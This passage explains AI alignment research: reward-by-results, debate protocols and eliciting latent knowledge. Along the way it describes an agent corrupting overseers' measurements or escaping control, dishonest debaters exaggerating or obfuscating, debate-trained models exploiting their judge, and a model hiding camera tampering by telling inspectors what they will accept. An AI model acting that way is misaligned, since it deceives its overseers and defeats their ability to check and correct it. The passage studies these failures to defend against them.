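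The agent can use its intuition about good layouts even if nobody understands that intuition, because people reward it for a network that runs well. Rewarding results avoids the first limit more directly than imitative generalisation does. In Christiano's comparison, the overseer in amplification judges an action before the agent takes it, so amplification can teach only actions that the overseer already recognises as good. Recursive reward modelling can also reward actions that looked odd at the time.

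The disadvantage is that people have to let the agent act before they can judge it. Waiting for results from real transit systems would be slow, and a simulation would be only as accurate as its assumptions. The agent is also stronger than the assistants checking it. If it corrupts their measurements, people will reward it for results that only look good, and if it escapes their control, people may not get another chance to correct it.

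Christiano expected developers to combine both kinds of judgement, with people and assistants rejecting any plan that looked dangerous in advance, then rewarding the rest by their results. This approach would fail only if a strong agent could overpower slightly weaker ones with a plan that had looked harmless. He found it quite plausible that this would become possible only long after AI had changed the world. But he didn't want his own research to depend on that guess, and he acknowledged that most researchers cared more about whether a method works in practice than about whether it could fail in some situation.

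### Debate with estimates

Christiano and Irving thought that debate and amplification would probably succeed or fail together. Both depend on dividing arguments into parts that people can judge, but debate adds an opponent with a reason to look for mistakes. In their physics experiments, Barnes and Christiano found several ways for a dishonest debater to avoid this scrutiny and changed the rules to prevent them.

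One trick is to use a vague word and decide later what it meant. Under the new rules, the system saves a copy of a debater whenever it makes a statement. The opponent can question the copy later, and because the copy doesn't know how the debate has developed, it can't adjust its answer to suit. (People can't be copied, so in the experiments a teammate who had seen only the earlier part of the debate answered instead.)

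A dishonest debater can also exaggerate. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true, and the dishonest debater says 99.99%. If the more confident debater wins whenever the claim is true, exaggeration wins 98% of the time. A logarithmic score prevents this by giving each debater the logarithm of the probability they assigned to the actual outcome. The honest debater then averages about −0.10 and the dishonest one about −0.18.

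These changes don't help with obfuscated arguments, because the honest debater still has to find the mistake. In June 2025, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras published a protocol called prover–estimator debate that removes this requirement. It gives the two models different jobs:

1. The prover divides a claim into smaller claims that would together support it.
2. The estimator gives the probability that each smaller claim is true.
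3. The prover picks one of these estimates and says whether it is too high or too low.
4. The models repeat the process with that claim until they reach one that a person can judge.

Suppose a dishonest prover presents an argument of 1,000 steps with one hidden mistake. The estimator can give every step a probability of 99.9%, which is the best estimate for anyone who can't find the mistake. If the prover can't find the mistake either, it can't reliably show which estimate is wrong. But a conclusion that needs all 1,000 steps now looks doubtful, so the prover hasn't established it. The estimator doesn't need much more computing power than the prover to do this.

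The same caution can also defeat an honest prover. If an argument has 1,000 independent steps that all have to be right, an estimate of 99.99% per step gives the conclusion a probability of about 90%. An estimate of 99.9% reduces this to 37%, and the models may be unable to determine which estimate is more accurate. The protocol's guarantee for honest provers therefore assumes that their arguments are *stable*, which roughly means that small errors in the estimates hardly change the conclusion. The 1,000-step argument is not stable, though a cost estimate based on 1,000 separate items may well be.

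One critic admired the mathematics but thought it should hardly change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for decomposition-based methods, and found it misleading to say that the protocol avoids obfuscation. A defender replied that the result should be significant news to most people who knew about the problem. Many of them had assumed that obfuscation would let false claims win, but under the protocol it can only keep true claims from winning. This improves safety, since a city would usually rather delay a good tram line than build a disastrous one. But a system that can't defend many of its correct conclusions will fall behind unaligned ones.

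It is also unclear whether training would find an estimator as good as the proof requires. Debate may also add too little reliability to justify the resources it takes, because language models trained on questions with checkable answers already do fairly well on questions whose answers are harder to check. A July 2026 research update reported that models trained with reinforcement learning on debate games proposed more accurate answers but also learned to exploit the judge.

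### Asking the model what it knows

The remaining approach is to get the knowledge out of the model directly. *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a 2021 report that Christiano co-wrote, considers a model that predicts what cameras and other sensors will show after a series of actions. Some actions would tamper with the cameras so that they showed happy people whatever was really happening. The model would "know" about the tampering, because predicting the pictures requires taking it into account. The problem is how to train the model to report the tampering to people.

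An overseer with this ability would have much of what informed oversight requires. People could ask whether anyone had tampered with the cameras and get an answer based on the model's own knowledge, however it was acquired. They wouldn't have to follow the model's reasoning or reconstruct it in a tree.

The obvious method is to train the model on questions that people can check and hope that it also answers the others honestly. But this training can't distinguish an honest model from one that predicts which answers people will accept. Suppose the model is trained to report faults in trams. When inspectors can find a fault, both kinds of model report it. Their answers differ only when the inspectors can't find the fault, and then the inspectors don't know which answer to reward.

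Christiano feared that training might even favour the second model. It already predicts what people will observe, so it needs only a simple addition to predict how they will score each answer. The honest model must translate its internal picture of the tram into human concepts, which could be much more complicated. Checking the answers for consistency doesn't solve this, since a capable model can also predict which inconsistencies people will notice.

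He listed several ideas that might help, and thought that a solution would probably need more than one of them:

- Honesty might take less computation. The other model has to work out the truth and then decide what to say, while the honest one can stop after working out the truth.
- An earlier version of the model might help to check the next one, and notice if its answers suddenly stopped being straightforward.
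- Even crude tools for looking inside the network might reveal whether it was predicting the inspectors' reactions.

One commenter doubted that honesty would save a model much effort, because an honest model also has to work out what the person wants to know in order to decide which of many true statements to make and how much detail to include. Another questioned whether there is always a hidden fact to report, since a question such as "What is Alice really thinking?" may not have a unique answer. In that case, people need a useful description more than access to the model's secret knowledge.

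Christiano left OpenAI in 2021, largely because he wanted to work on theoretical questions like these. That spring, he estimated about a 50% chance of finding an alignment algorithm that looks on paper as if it should work. He thought most people around him considered this unlikely but were glad he was going to try.
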